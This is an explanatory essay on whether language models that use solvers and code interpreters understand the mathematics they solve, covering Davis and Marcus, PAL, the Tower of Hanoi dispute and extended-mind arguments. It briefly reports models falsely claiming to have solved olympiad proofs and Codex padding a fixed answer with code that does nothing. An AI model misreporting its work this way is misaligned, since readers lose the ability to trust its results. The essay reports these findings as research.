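Even when GPT-4 had a workable plan, it often could not write a request that the tool could use, or could not use the reply. Davis and Aaronson call these "interface" failures. GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War without success and then gave no answer, although it can give the date without any tool. On a problem that required an answer in astronomical units, Wolfram Alpha returned the correct distance in metres, but GPT-4 failed in eight calls to get the conversion, which takes one division.

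In a probability problem, Wolfram Alpha returned an exact fraction with 1,521 digits in the numerator and 1,522 in the denominator. GPT-4 could not estimate its value and did not ask for a decimal. Dividing the first few digits of the numerator by the first few of the denominator and moving the decimal point one place would have given an estimate.

GPT-4 also misjudged which steps to delegate. It sent Wolfram Alpha the formula F = m*a and asked for F, which only returned m*a. In the Code Interpreter run, it worked through a compound-interest problem year by year in text and got it wrong, although a short Python loop could have computed the answer. It also tried to estimate a tiny probability by simulation, which rarely works because the event may not occur even once in the trials.

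Some results were much better. Both set-ups found the probability that a random point in a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 100 is less than 1 unit from the boundary. A point is at least that far away only if every coordinate is between 1 and 99, so the answer is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87. In general, GPT-4 did best on problems that a single formula could solve. Its solution to one problem was more elegant than Davis's, and in another, about radioactive decay, it correctly accounted for something Davis had missed.

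These results support Davis's 2022 concession as much as his criticism. Converting the problems from English remained difficult even with access to powerful software, and many of the errors occurred at that step. Davis and Aaronson draw no conclusion about understanding. They write that even a perfect score on such a small and unsystematic collection would hardly show that a system "understands" the subject.

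Davis went further in *Getting GPT to work with external tools is harder than you think* (2023), an essay with Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. They found that neither GPT-4 nor the tools had enough common-sense knowledge to translate word problems reliably, and that GPT-4 did not reliably understand how to use the tools. They accept the comparison with people who use calculators, and see the plug-ins as a crude version of the hybrid systems they have long recommended, which combine neural networks with symbolic software. But they do not think the solver understands mathematics either. In their view, language models predict likely words, software like Wolfram Alpha applies operations to symbols, and a "true understanding of elementary mathematics and its uses" requires something deeper than both.

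### From tools to written proofs

In September 2024, Davis gave the same 105 problems to o1-preview, an OpenAI model designed to reason at length before answering. *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (Davis, 2024) reports a significant improvement, although the results were still well short of perfect and the model often had trouble with problems involving spatial reasoning.

In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, Davis and Marcus (2025) discuss a test of leading models on the proof problems of that year's USA Math Olympiad, in which none scored above 5%. They were most worried that the models always claimed to have solved the problems. They contrast this with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, two Google DeepMind systems that had reached roughly silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Those systems could fail to find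 a proof but could not produce a false one, a strength that Davis and Marcus credit to their partial reliance on hand-written symbolic software.

Davis had a different complaint about systems of that kind. In his undated poem *AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad*, he points out that they needed a person to translate each problem into their notation, and he calls reading mathematics "a difficult but necessary art". This complicates his 2022 position. If reading a problem and formalizing it is a necessary part of mathematics, Codex did some of the mathematics when it translated questions into SymPy calls.

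In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced systems that scored 35 out of 42 at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The answers were written proofs, and OpenAI described its system as a language model. Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold*, call the results "awfully impressive". They do not credit a solver with the work, and one of their open questions is whether the systems could be combined with computational tools.

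Davis and Marcus instead criticise the quality of some of the proofs. For a geometry problem, DeepMind's system gave a proof in the style of Euclid, while OpenAI's turned the problem into equations and worked through more than 300 lines of algebra. They suggest that this "may reflect a limit" in the system's understanding. In 2022, Davis had objected that Codex left the algebra to SymPy. OpenAI's system did the algebra itself, and the objection was that it had not found the geometric idea. Its proof was still correct, so this is at most evidence of a less insightful kind of understanding.

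The same essay says that only one theorem of middling importance had ever been proved autonomously by an AI system, the Robbins conjecture in 1996. It also calls a prediction of AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year "pure fantasy". The claim about theorems is now out of date. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that an AI model resolved a problem in July 2026 that had been open since 1939. According to De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic employee who had made the July announcement, announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November. The essay dates from July 2025, before these results, and was the latest item on Davis's list of *Writings for a general audience* as of February 2026.

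Marcus did comment on an earlier result, OpenAI's May 2026 disproof of a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, he quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who says that the model did this through long written reasoning, without the elaborate supporting software that most earlier systems needed. Newport still compares such models to the design software that helps architects plan more daring buildings. In that comparison the model itself is the tool, as SymPy was in Davis's argument, and the mathematicians who use it are the architects.

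Hand-built software is still used in some of this work, but often in a different role, such as checking proofs. In *Mathematics and AI*, Goldberg (2026), an Oxford computer scientist who had not expected the change, says that a single prompt can now be enough to solve some difficult research problems. Her sample prompt asks the model to solve the problem and produce a proof that Lean, a proof assistant, can check. The model may run other programs along the way, but it has to find the proof that Lean checks.

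De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, and that the recent AI proofs fall short of this. Their objection resembles the complaint about the 300 lines of algebra, but it concerns what human readers understand, so it would apply equally to a proof that a model found without a solver.

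## The case that formulating the problem is the mathematics

Davis argues that the credit for a solution belongs to whatever carries out the steps. The opposing view is that it belongs to whatever works out which steps to take, because choosing the variables, the constraints and the method is the part of mathematics that needs understanding, and the rest is routine. A separate argument is that the solver does real mathematical work, but that the model and the solver form one system, which deserves the credit. A person can accept either argument without the other.

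### Reasoning in code instead of words

Two groups published almost the same method in November 2022. Gao, Madaan and colleagues, in *PAL*, called theirs program-aided language models. Chen, Ma and colleagues, in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, presented theirs as a way to separate computation from reasoning. Both started from chain-of-thought prompting, a kind of few-shot prompting in which the solved examples include the reasoning in words. A model that imitates such examples also does its arithmetic in words, and in 2022 it often got it wrong.

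Gao and colleagues rewrote the examples as Python and left out the answers. In one of them, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the question is how much she has left. The program amounts to this:

```python
dollars_at_start = 23
price_of_all_bagels = 5 * 3
dollars_left = dollars_at_start - price_of_all_bagels
```

The model writes a similar program for the new question, and a Python interpreter runs it. The program doesn't contain the values 15 and 8, because the model never has to calculate them.

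Chen and colleagues also let the model call SymPy to solve equations. In one example, the unknown is the interest rate x at which a deposit of 20,000 earns 1,000 more in three years with compound interest than with simple interest. The equation is 20,000(1 + x)³ − 20,000 − 60,000x = 1,000, and the solution is about 12.6%. Their single-line version of the equation has 2,000 in place of the second 20,000, apparently a misprint. That version has no positive solution, so no solver could recover the interest rate from it.

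Both groups used Codex for their main comparisons. GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Gao and colleagues made GSM-Hard from it by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. FinQA has questions about financial reports.

| Benchmark | Reasoning in words | Writing a program | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.6% | 72.0% | Gao and colleagues |
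| GSM-Hard | 23.1% | 61.2% | Gao and colleagues |
| GSM8K | 63.1% | 71.6% | Chen and colleagues |
| FinQA | 40.4% | 64.5% | Chen and colleagues |

These scores are now history. Even GPT-4, which Chen and colleagues added later, solved 92.0% of GSM8K in words and 97.2% with programs.

### What was left for the model to do

The results on GSM-Hard are good evidence for the formulation argument. Gao and colleagues compared Codex's written reasoning on 25 questions before and after a number in each was replaced with a larger one. In 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical, so the larger number had mostly caused errors in the arithmetic, not in the plan. We would not usually say that a student who makes a mistake multiplying seven-digit numbers has misunderstood the word problem.

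Chen and colleagues found that Codex's score also depended on how it wrote its programs. When they replaced the meaningful variable names with a, b and c, the GSM8K score fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. When they had Codex write one final equation instead of building it up in steps, the score fell to 45.8%. Variable names do not affect how well Python runs a program, so the interpreter cannot have caused the first drop. Codex set up the problems better when its code stayed close to the language of the question.

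The errors that remained were in formulating the problem. Chen and colleagues examined 198 wrong answers on TAT-QA, a benchmark about tables and text from financial documents. In 47% of them the program used the wrong values, in 33% it had the wrong logic, and in 15% it had both faults. They judged the other 5% correct after all.

Writing code does not correct errors in formulating a problem. Gao and colleagues illustrate the weakness of reasoning in words with a problem about a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and takes back 6 unsold ones from a shop. The model subtracts the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them, and gets 62 when the answer is 74. Its arithmetic is correct, since 200 − 132 − 6 is 62, so an interpreter given the same expression would return the same wrong answer.

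Having a model write a program does not cleanly separate reasoning from computation. Gao and colleagues write that their method hands over "the calculation and some of the reasoning" to the interpreter. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, Chen and colleagues found that programs helped most with equations, symbolic problems, combinatorics and problems with many repeated steps, and made little difference on plain arithmetic. Giving a calculator to a model that reasoned in words raised its GSM8K score by only 2.3 points, though they attribute this partly to the rigid way the calculator corrected the text. Some of the benefit of programs must therefore have come from something other than accurate arithmetic.

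This matters because the formulation argument depends on the rest being routine. A cubic equation like the one for the interest rate is routine today because mathematicians found a general method in the sixteenth century and programmers later put it into software. Choosing the operations is nearly the whole bagel problem, but when students find a derivative from the definition, the supposedly routine algebra is what the teacher wants to see. By the same argument, a model also earns no credit when someone else formulates the problem, as a person did for Codex in the circle problem.

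### The Tower of Hanoi

In 2025, researchers disagreed about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solution takes a few lines to program but thousands of lines to write out. The puzzle has three pegs, one of which holds a stack of discs with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

The largest disc can move to its target only when all the others are on the spare peg. So the way to move n discs is to move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the n − 1 discs on top of it. The same method moves the n − 1 discs, and so on until there are none left to move. A procedure that calls itself on a smaller case in this way is called a recursion:

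```python
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
        print("disc", n, "from", source, "to", target)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)

hanoi(15, 0, 2, 1)
```

If M(n) is the number of moves for n discs, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 and M(0) = 0, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Eight discs take 255 moves and fifteen take 32,767.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked models that reason at length before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, to list the moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs and then fell to zero. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. The researchers took these results as a sign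 of fundamental limits in the models' reasoning.

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment that credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the solution for fifteen discs takes more than 300,000 tokens, but Shojaee and colleagues allowed only 64,000. Lawsen therefore asked four models to write a function in Lua, a programming language, that prints the fifteen-disc solution. The comment reports "very high accuracy" with fewer than 5,000 tokens but gives no accuracy figures, and Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for a strong statistical result. Only one of the four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was among those Shojaee and colleagues had tested.

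Lawsen's point about length is correct for fifteen discs, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all puzzles with more than twelve. But length does not explain the failures at eight discs, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the models usually made an illegal or wrong move long before the end, around move 40 of 255 for eight discs. In a follow-up, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), the models still failed even though no answer reached the 30,000-token limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that breaking the puzzle into stages did not remove the failures either.

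Small slips could account for some of this. If each token is right with probability p, a list of T tokens is entirely right with probability pᵀ. At 99.9% per token, even a model that knew the method would list the eight-disc solution correctly only about 8% of the time. Lawsen mentions this formula but thinks it is unfair to models, since they can adapt to their limitations.

Another of the Apple group's results is harder to explain by slips alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs, but with twelve it made an error before move 50. The recursive solution for twelve discs starts by moving eleven discs to the spare peg, and that step starts by moving ten discs to the target peg, so the first 1,023 moves are the same as the full ten-disc solution. A model following the recursion would have made the opening moves equally reliably in both puzzles.

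So Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not reliably carry out the recursion, but it may still have had the method. Shojaee and colleagues also put the algorithm in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same number of discs as before. They call this surprising, because following a method should be easier than finding one. But the result also makes the move list a weaker test of whether a model can find the method, since models that have been given the method fail in the same way.

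### A textbook routine

Lawsen concludes that the Lua functions demonstrate "intact reasoning capabilities". Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a program would reveal nothing about how well a model understands the problem. The recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi is a favourite example in programming courses, and Lawsen's prompt names the puzzle. Success with fifteen discs is also no more impressive than success with three, because only one number in the program changes.

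Most programmers learned this method from a textbook, so learning it that way does not rule out understanding it. A better test would change the rules, for example by letting discs move only between neighbouring pegs. Even with a single disc, the textbook program would then make an illegal move, straight from peg 0 to peg 2. A correct program has to move the n − 1 smaller discs all the way across three times and the largest disc twice, which takes 3ⁿ − 1 moves, or 14,348,906 for fifteen discs. Someone who knows why the original recursion works can find the new one. Neither side of the dispute tried such a variant.

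Even if a model recalls the recursion, writing it differs from calling a library. When Codex called SymPy's differentiation routine, SymPy supplied the rules for derivatives, but Python has no built-in routine for the Tower of Hanoi. The interpreter keeps track of the unfinished calls and prints the moves, but the model's code contains the idea of reducing n discs to n − 1. A reader can also get a proof from the code. If the function works for n − 1 discs, it works for n, because the largest disc never blocks the smaller ones. Davis's premise that the method belongs to the solver's programmers does not fit this case, though the method may still belong to a textbook author.

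Shojaee and colleagues come close to accepting this distinction. They write that tools become valuable when the code for a problem is unknown and a model has to develop it. They object to counting standard code as evidence, and compare this to a student wanting to use software in an exam on integration by hand. The comparison suits the derivative question better than the puzzle. A teacher testing whether students understand the Tower of Hanoi would be more likely to ask for the recursion than for 255 moves.

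Shojaee and colleagues also appeal to the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and so seems competent without understanding anything. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that a model can use tools well without understanding the problem. But the person in the room carries out every step by hand and makes no mistakes, so if the thought experiment works, a perfect list of moves would not demonstrate understanding either.

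### Explaining a procedure and following it

The puzzle is one case of a more general mismatch. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. The model answered that 9.11 is larger and gave 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21. When asked how to compare decimals, it explained the procedure correctly and compared the same two numbers as an example, this time getting the right result.

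Zhang argues that models learn to describe procedures and to produce calculations as two separate kinds of text, and that nothing in their training makes the description guide the calculation. To test this, Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as an instruction, an equation and a sentence containing the result. In LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, the representations of the instructions clustered apart from those of the other two forms. This is weak evidence for a split between describing a procedure and carrying it out. The equations and sentences both contain the answer, while the instructions explain a method, so a model would probably represent them differently even without such a split.

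In Zhang's account, delegation avoids the problem because the model only needs to recognise a multiplication and send it to a calculator. Zhang cites Lawsen's Lua functions as a striking example. The model still has to recognise the type of problem, choose a suitable tool and judge whether it could do the work reliably without one. Zhang doubts that models can make that last judgement well enough. GPT-4, for example, worked through compound interest in text when it could have run a short loop.

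This only partly supports the formulation argument. Zhang uses "comprehension" to mean what an observer would infer from a good explanation, and regards both explanations and calculations as the completion of familiar patterns. If a student recited the rule for decimals and then called 9.11 the larger number, most teachers would suspect that the student had only memorized the rule. But many students can explain a method and still make mistakes in long calculations, and we usually credit them with understanding it. The decimal example is more damaging than the puzzle because following the rule takes only one step.

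Zhang also predicts that the gap will persist in larger models and other model families unless their architecture changes. Zhang's theoretical argument is about what a network can compute in one pass, while producing a single token, and Zhang accepts that writing out intermediate steps lets it compute more. OpenAI's system at the 2025 Olympiad worked through more than 300 lines of algebra in a correct proof, so models can carry out at least some of the methods they describe. Experiments are needed to show how far they get without the solver.

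### The model and its solver as one system

A familiar reply to Searle is that the person in the Chinese room does not understand Chinese but the whole room does. The one-system argument applies the same idea to a model and its solver. The argument's best-known source is *The extended mind* (1998), in which Clark and Chalmers argue that people's thinking can take place partly outside their heads.

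Clark and Chalmers use the example of Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the rotation takes about 1,000. Players therefore use the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers propose that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head, which is known as the parity principle. They add that some of the "epistemic credit" then belongs to the world. Davis wanted to divide this same credit between the network and SymPy.

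They also describe what makes a person and an object a single "coupled system". Each affects the other, both actively help produce the behaviour, and the person can do less without the object. The connection must also be reliable, so that the object is generally there when needed. A pocket calculator could qualify if its owner always had it to hand.

Codex and SymPy in 2022 do not fit this description well. The interaction went one way, because Codex wrote its program and never saw the result. A model that runs code, reads the output and decides what to do next fits much better. Whether the connection is reliable depends on the people who run the model, since the same model may have an interpreter in one product and none in another. In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Trott warns against confusing a bare language model with a product that includes such software.

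Clark and Chalmers set stricter conditions for beliefs. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps the address of a museum in a notebook, and they argue that he believes the museum is there even before he looks it up. Clark and Chalmers point to four features of the case:

1. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
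3. He accepts what he finds there automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They are less sure that the last condition is necessary. A model with a solver could meet the first condition if it always had the solver and regularly used it. GPT-4 did not meet the second when it called Wolfram Alpha 40 times for one date and got nothing useful. The model clearly fails the fourth, because SymPy's developers, not the model, chose SymPy's rules.

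The condition of automatic acceptance has the odd consequence that a careful user, who checks what a tool returns, is less closely joined to it than a careless one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) makes this point about people who use language models. Teams of people and models fail mainly through automatic acceptance, so a person who uses a model well has "consulted" it rather than extended their mind. By the same standard, a model would be using a tool if it checked SymPy's output against a rough estimate, but would be part of a larger mind if it copied the output without checking.

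One can avoid this result by separating beliefs from processes. The philosopher Gertler, a critic of the extended mind, distinguishes the claim about Otto's beliefs from an earlier claim about processing, which would cover a calculator that someone always carries and regularly uses. A solver is like the calculator because it works something out and does not store what the model believes, so the relevant tests are the parity principle and reliable coupling. Integrating a function in one's head is thinking, so by the parity principle SymPy's integration counts as part of the system's thinking. Some later supporters of the extended mind drop the requirement that a tool do what a brain could do. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains that, in their view, a tool can also extend thinking by doing something different that complements it. This version suits a solver that can do what the model cannot.

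Those who have applied these ideas to language models disagree about the result. *The Library Theorem* (2026) treats a model with an indexed set of files as "a different cognitive system", provided that it consults the files. In *ChatGPT, extended* (2025), Smart, Clowes and Clark connected a GPT model to a database of 58 works by Andy Clark, who co-wrote both this paper and the 1998 article, and concluded that the combination was not an extended AI system. In that system, a separate application searches the database and puts the results in the prompt. A model that decides when to call a solver has a more active part in the exchange.

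### Being coupled to a tool

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa make the standard objection in "Defending the Bounds of Cognition", a chapter of Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010). They argue that coupling an object to a thinker does not make the object part of the thinking. A mathematician may use a pencil throughout a long calculation, but nobody supposes that the pencil does any of the mathematics. Similarly, a model may depend completely on SymPy, and SymPy may still be a separate tool that the model uses.

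Clark and Chalmers can answer that they never relied on coupling alone. They care about the role an object plays, and SymPy plays a much larger role than a pencil because it transforms the equations itself. Adams and Aizawa further object that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while marks on paper have meaning only because people interpret them. SymPy's symbols seem to be like the marks, but many people would say the same of a language model's tokens. If they are right, the objection applies equally to the model and gives no reason to credit it over SymPy.

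The one-system argument also replaces the original question about understanding with one about solving problems. Even if Codex and SymPy together count as a single system, that system could earn full marks for finding a derivative without understanding what a derivative is. When the question asked for the definition, Codex chose the wrong routine and SymPy ran it correctly. Neither took a limit, so the combined system did not take one either.

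## Whether the programs contain the mathematics

A program can lead to a correct answer without containing a valid way of finding it. Davis noticed an example among the programs that Drori and colleagues published. The question was whether the series 1 − 1/4 + 1/9 − 1/16 + …, or Σ(−1)ⁿ⁺¹/n² for short, converges, meaning that its running total settles on a finite value. Codex's program amounts to this:

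```python
from sympy import Sum, limit, oo, symbols
n = symbols('n')
series = Sum((-1)**(n + 1)/n**2, (n, 1, oo))
limit(series, n, oo)
"""The series converges."""
```

The fourth line instructs SymPy to take the limit of the whole series as n goes to infinity. But n only numbers the terms, and the series already includes all of them, so taking the limit has no effect. Davis reports that SymPy returns the series unchanged, and the program never uses this result. It ends with a fixed sentence, which a Python notebook displays because it comes last. The same sentence would appear if someone replaced the series with 1/2 − 2/3 + 3/4 − …, which diverges because its terms do not shrink to zero.

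SymPy does have a test for convergence. With `print(series.is_convergent())` in place of the last two lines, the program prints True for the original series and False for the divergent one. Whoever writes that line has to know that convergence is the property to check, but not how to check it.

A proof shows why the alternating series 1 − 1/4 + 1/9 − 1/16 + … converges. For n of 2 or more, 1/n² is less than 1/(n(n − 1)), which equals 1/(n − 1) − 1/n. When these differences are added up, everything cancels except the first 1, so the terms of Σ1/n² after the first total less than 1, and the whole sum is less than 2. The terms the alternating series adds, 1 + 1/9 + 1/25 + …, and the terms it subtracts, 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/36 + …, all come from Σ1/n², so both totals are finite. The alternating series is the difference between these two totals, so it converges.

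SymPy contributed nothing to Codex's answer, so this program is another exception to Davis's claim that SymPy finds the solution "in all cases". Codex supplied the answer itself, as GPT-3 did when it answered in words, and put irrelevant code in front of it. The solved example in the prompt had the same fault. The system took its examples from questions Codex had already answered correctly, so a faulty program that passed the answer check could be used as an example for later programs.

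### Six classes of program

Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, measured how often models write programs that do not rest on mathematics. They tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on ASDiv, a collection of grade-school word problems, keeping only the harder types, such as those about greatest common divisors or systems of equations. They sorted the programs into six classes, three of which they call "grounded" in mathematics:

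- a call to a library function for a mathematical concept, such as `math.gcd`
- basic arithmetic, if the problem needs nothing more
- the model's own code for something that a library function could have done

They call the other three ungrounded:

- a brute-force search that no mathematical knowledge guides
- disorganised code, whose steps do not fit together
- "no logic", where the program returns an answer without working it out

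Two of the researchers labelled 300 programs by hand, line by line, because people had often disagreed when they gave each program a single label. They trained an automatic classifier on 210 of the programs and tested it on the rest. The classifier counts features of the code, such as function calls, loops and unused variables. Its labels matched the hand labels 81% of the time, while those from OpenAI's o3-mini, which was given a description of the classes, matched 73% of the time. But the classifier correctly identified only 16% of the disorganised programs. It also doesn't analyse what the code means, so it would probably have counted Codex's program for the series as a library call.

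The classifier then sorted all the programs. The table gives each model's share of ungrounded programs and its accuracy in three of the classes.

| Model | Ungrounded programs | Accuracy with library calls | Accuracy with brute-force search | Accuracy with no logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 35.7% | 53.7% | 57.5% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 29% | 48.0% | 47.6% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 86.0% | 68.4% | 63.6% |
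| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 90.5% | 77.7% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |

Brute-force searches made up 20% of GPT-4's programs and 26% of Llama's, while StarCoder2 more often returned an answer without any working (16%). The two GPT models did better with library calls, but the other three did about as well or better with ungrounded programs. Al-Khalili and colleagues warn that the GPT models and Qwen wrote too few ungrounded programs for firm conclusions.

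On MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems from the MATH benchmark, the three models tested wrote about half as many programs with library calls and twice as many ungrounded ones. Qwen got 48.6% right with library calls, 60.2% with brute-force search and 62.5% with no logic. These figures are less certain because the researchers checked the classifier only on grade-school problems. Many of GPT-4o-mini's "no logic" programs contained a full solution in their comments, so the model had worked the problem out in words.

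A model's accuracy in one class can't be compared directly with its accuracy in another, because the problems differ. A model may search when the range of possible answers is small and call a library when the problem is harder. The comparison still shows that, at least for these models, a correct answer is poor evidence of how the model reached it.

### Library calls and complete searches

Al-Khalili and colleagues count a library call as grounded in mathematics because they measure whether the model chose a relevant concept. Davis asked what carried out the steps, so he counts the call as the solver's work. Codex's one-line program for differentiation would be in Al-Khalili and colleagues' best class, but it was Davis's main example of a problem the network had not solved.

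For many of the ASDiv problems, most of the difficulty is in choosing the concept. If one bus leaves every 12 minutes and another every 18, a student asked when they will next leave together has to see that the answer is a least common multiple, and a program that calls `math.lcm` contains that step. But a library call does not guarantee that the model chose the right concept. Al-Khalili and colleagues inspected 20 library-call programs by Llama and StarCoder2 to find out why these models did badly, and 18 used the wrong one.

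One of their hand-labelled programs shows how far the classes can be from a judgement about understanding. It multiplies 4 and 13 to find their least common multiple, with a comment that the numbers are coprime (they have no common factor above 1), which is why the product is the right answer. The researchers labelled the program "no logic" because they did not count reasoning in comments. They would have counted a program that called `math.lcm(4, 13)` as grounded, although it contains less of the mathematics.

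The later version of the paper, *Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics* (2025), describes reliance on memorised information and exhaustive searches as "unsound reasoning". This is too harsh on searches, because a search that covers every possible case is a proof.

*Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) includes a transcript in which a model counts the whole numbers up to 100 that equal a + b + ab for two different positive whole numbers a and b. The model's program tries pairs and stops increasing b once the result passes 100. In a comment in its next program, the model justifies stopping there because the expression equals a + b(1 + a), which increases with b when a is fixed. The search therefore misses no qualifying numbers, and its answer of 70 is certain.

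A person could get the same answer by noticing that a + b + ab + 1 = (a + 1)(b + 1). So a number n qualifies if n + 1 is a product of two different whole numbers greater than 1. There are 74 composite numbers up to 101, and only the squares of the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 fail, which leaves 70. This argument explains the answer better than the search does, but both are valid.

### Correct answers with weaker reasoning

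Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, compared how the same models reason with and without a Python interpreter. They argue that access to the tool narrows a model's reasoning to what the tool can compute, and call this "tool-induced myopia". A model shows it when, for example, it uses a search in place of a proof or a few numerical checks in place of a general argument, but not when it uses code only to carry out a calculation within a complete derivation.

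They collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-5, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them. They used four measures:

- Final-answer accuracy covers all the problems, while the other three measures apply only to solutions with correct answers.
- The miss rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that GPT-5 cannot find in the model's solution.
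- The win rate comes from a direct comparison. GPT-5 reads the tool-free and tool-enabled solutions in random order, scores both for errors of logic, assumption, creativity (choosing a bad strategy) and algebra, and picks the one with the lower error score.
- The step score comes from a smaller model, trained on about 800,000 labelled steps to tell correct ones from incorrect ones.

In the table, the tool-free result comes before the arrow and the tool-enabled result after it. All figures are percentages.

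| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Miss rate | Tool-enabled win rate | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
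| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

On average, the models gave more correct answers with the tool, but their reasoning was worse on all three other measures. Mistakes in algebra and arithmetic became rarer, while errors of logic, assumption and creativity became more common for nearly all the models.

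Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also grouped the tool-enabled solutions by how many times the model had run code, from three or fewer to twelve or more. For most models, GPT-5 preferred the tool-free solution more often as the number of calls rose, and the other two measures usually worsened too. The length and complexity of the code made no clear difference. But a model probably runs code more often on harder problems, where its reasoning would be weaker anyway, so the grouping doesn't show whether running code weakened the reasoning.

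### Two solutions under the hand check

To check whether the measures were detecting something real, two of the researchers read solutions that had correct answers but for which GPT-5 had preferred the tool-free version and the step-scoring model had found errors. They took the ten with the highest miss rates from each model. They found tool-induced myopia in 38 of the 70 (54.3%), so almost half were false alarms even among the most suspicious cases. Because the researchers selected these cases, the figure does not estimate how common tool-induced myopia is.

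In one of the confirmed cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. It called the smallest number n and worked out, without code, the case where the third product is (n + 4)(n + 5). This gave n = 6, since 6·9 + 7·8 = 10·11. It then ran a script that checked all the pairings for n up to some bound. The script also found solutions starting at 1 and 2, and Gemini wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

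The solution does not show that no larger n could work, but a single inequality does. The third product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5), and the other two add to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). They can be equal only if n² − 3n − 18 ≤ 0, or (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, so n is at most 6. With this bound, Gemini's search becomes a complete proof. Gemini had written the same quadratic, as an equation, when it worked out the case by hand.

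A solution by OpenAI's o4-mini was much further from a proof. The task was to find the largest number of cells a chess king can visit on a 7 × 7 board without repeating one, if it starts in a corner and can't move straight up or down. The model gave the correct answer, 43, but to show that the king could not visit more cells, it only mentioned a "sharper" counting argument that it never gave. To show that a path of 43 cells exists, it referred to a possible computer search.

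o4-mini's solution does not contain the main idea of the problem, which is that the king alternates between odd-numbered and even-numbered columns because every move takes it to a neighbouring column. The even columns contain only 21 cells, so the king can visit at most 22 in the odd columns, for a total of 43. A search could find a path of 43 cells, but ruling out 44 by search would mean checking an enormous number of paths.

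### Attempts to restore the reasoning

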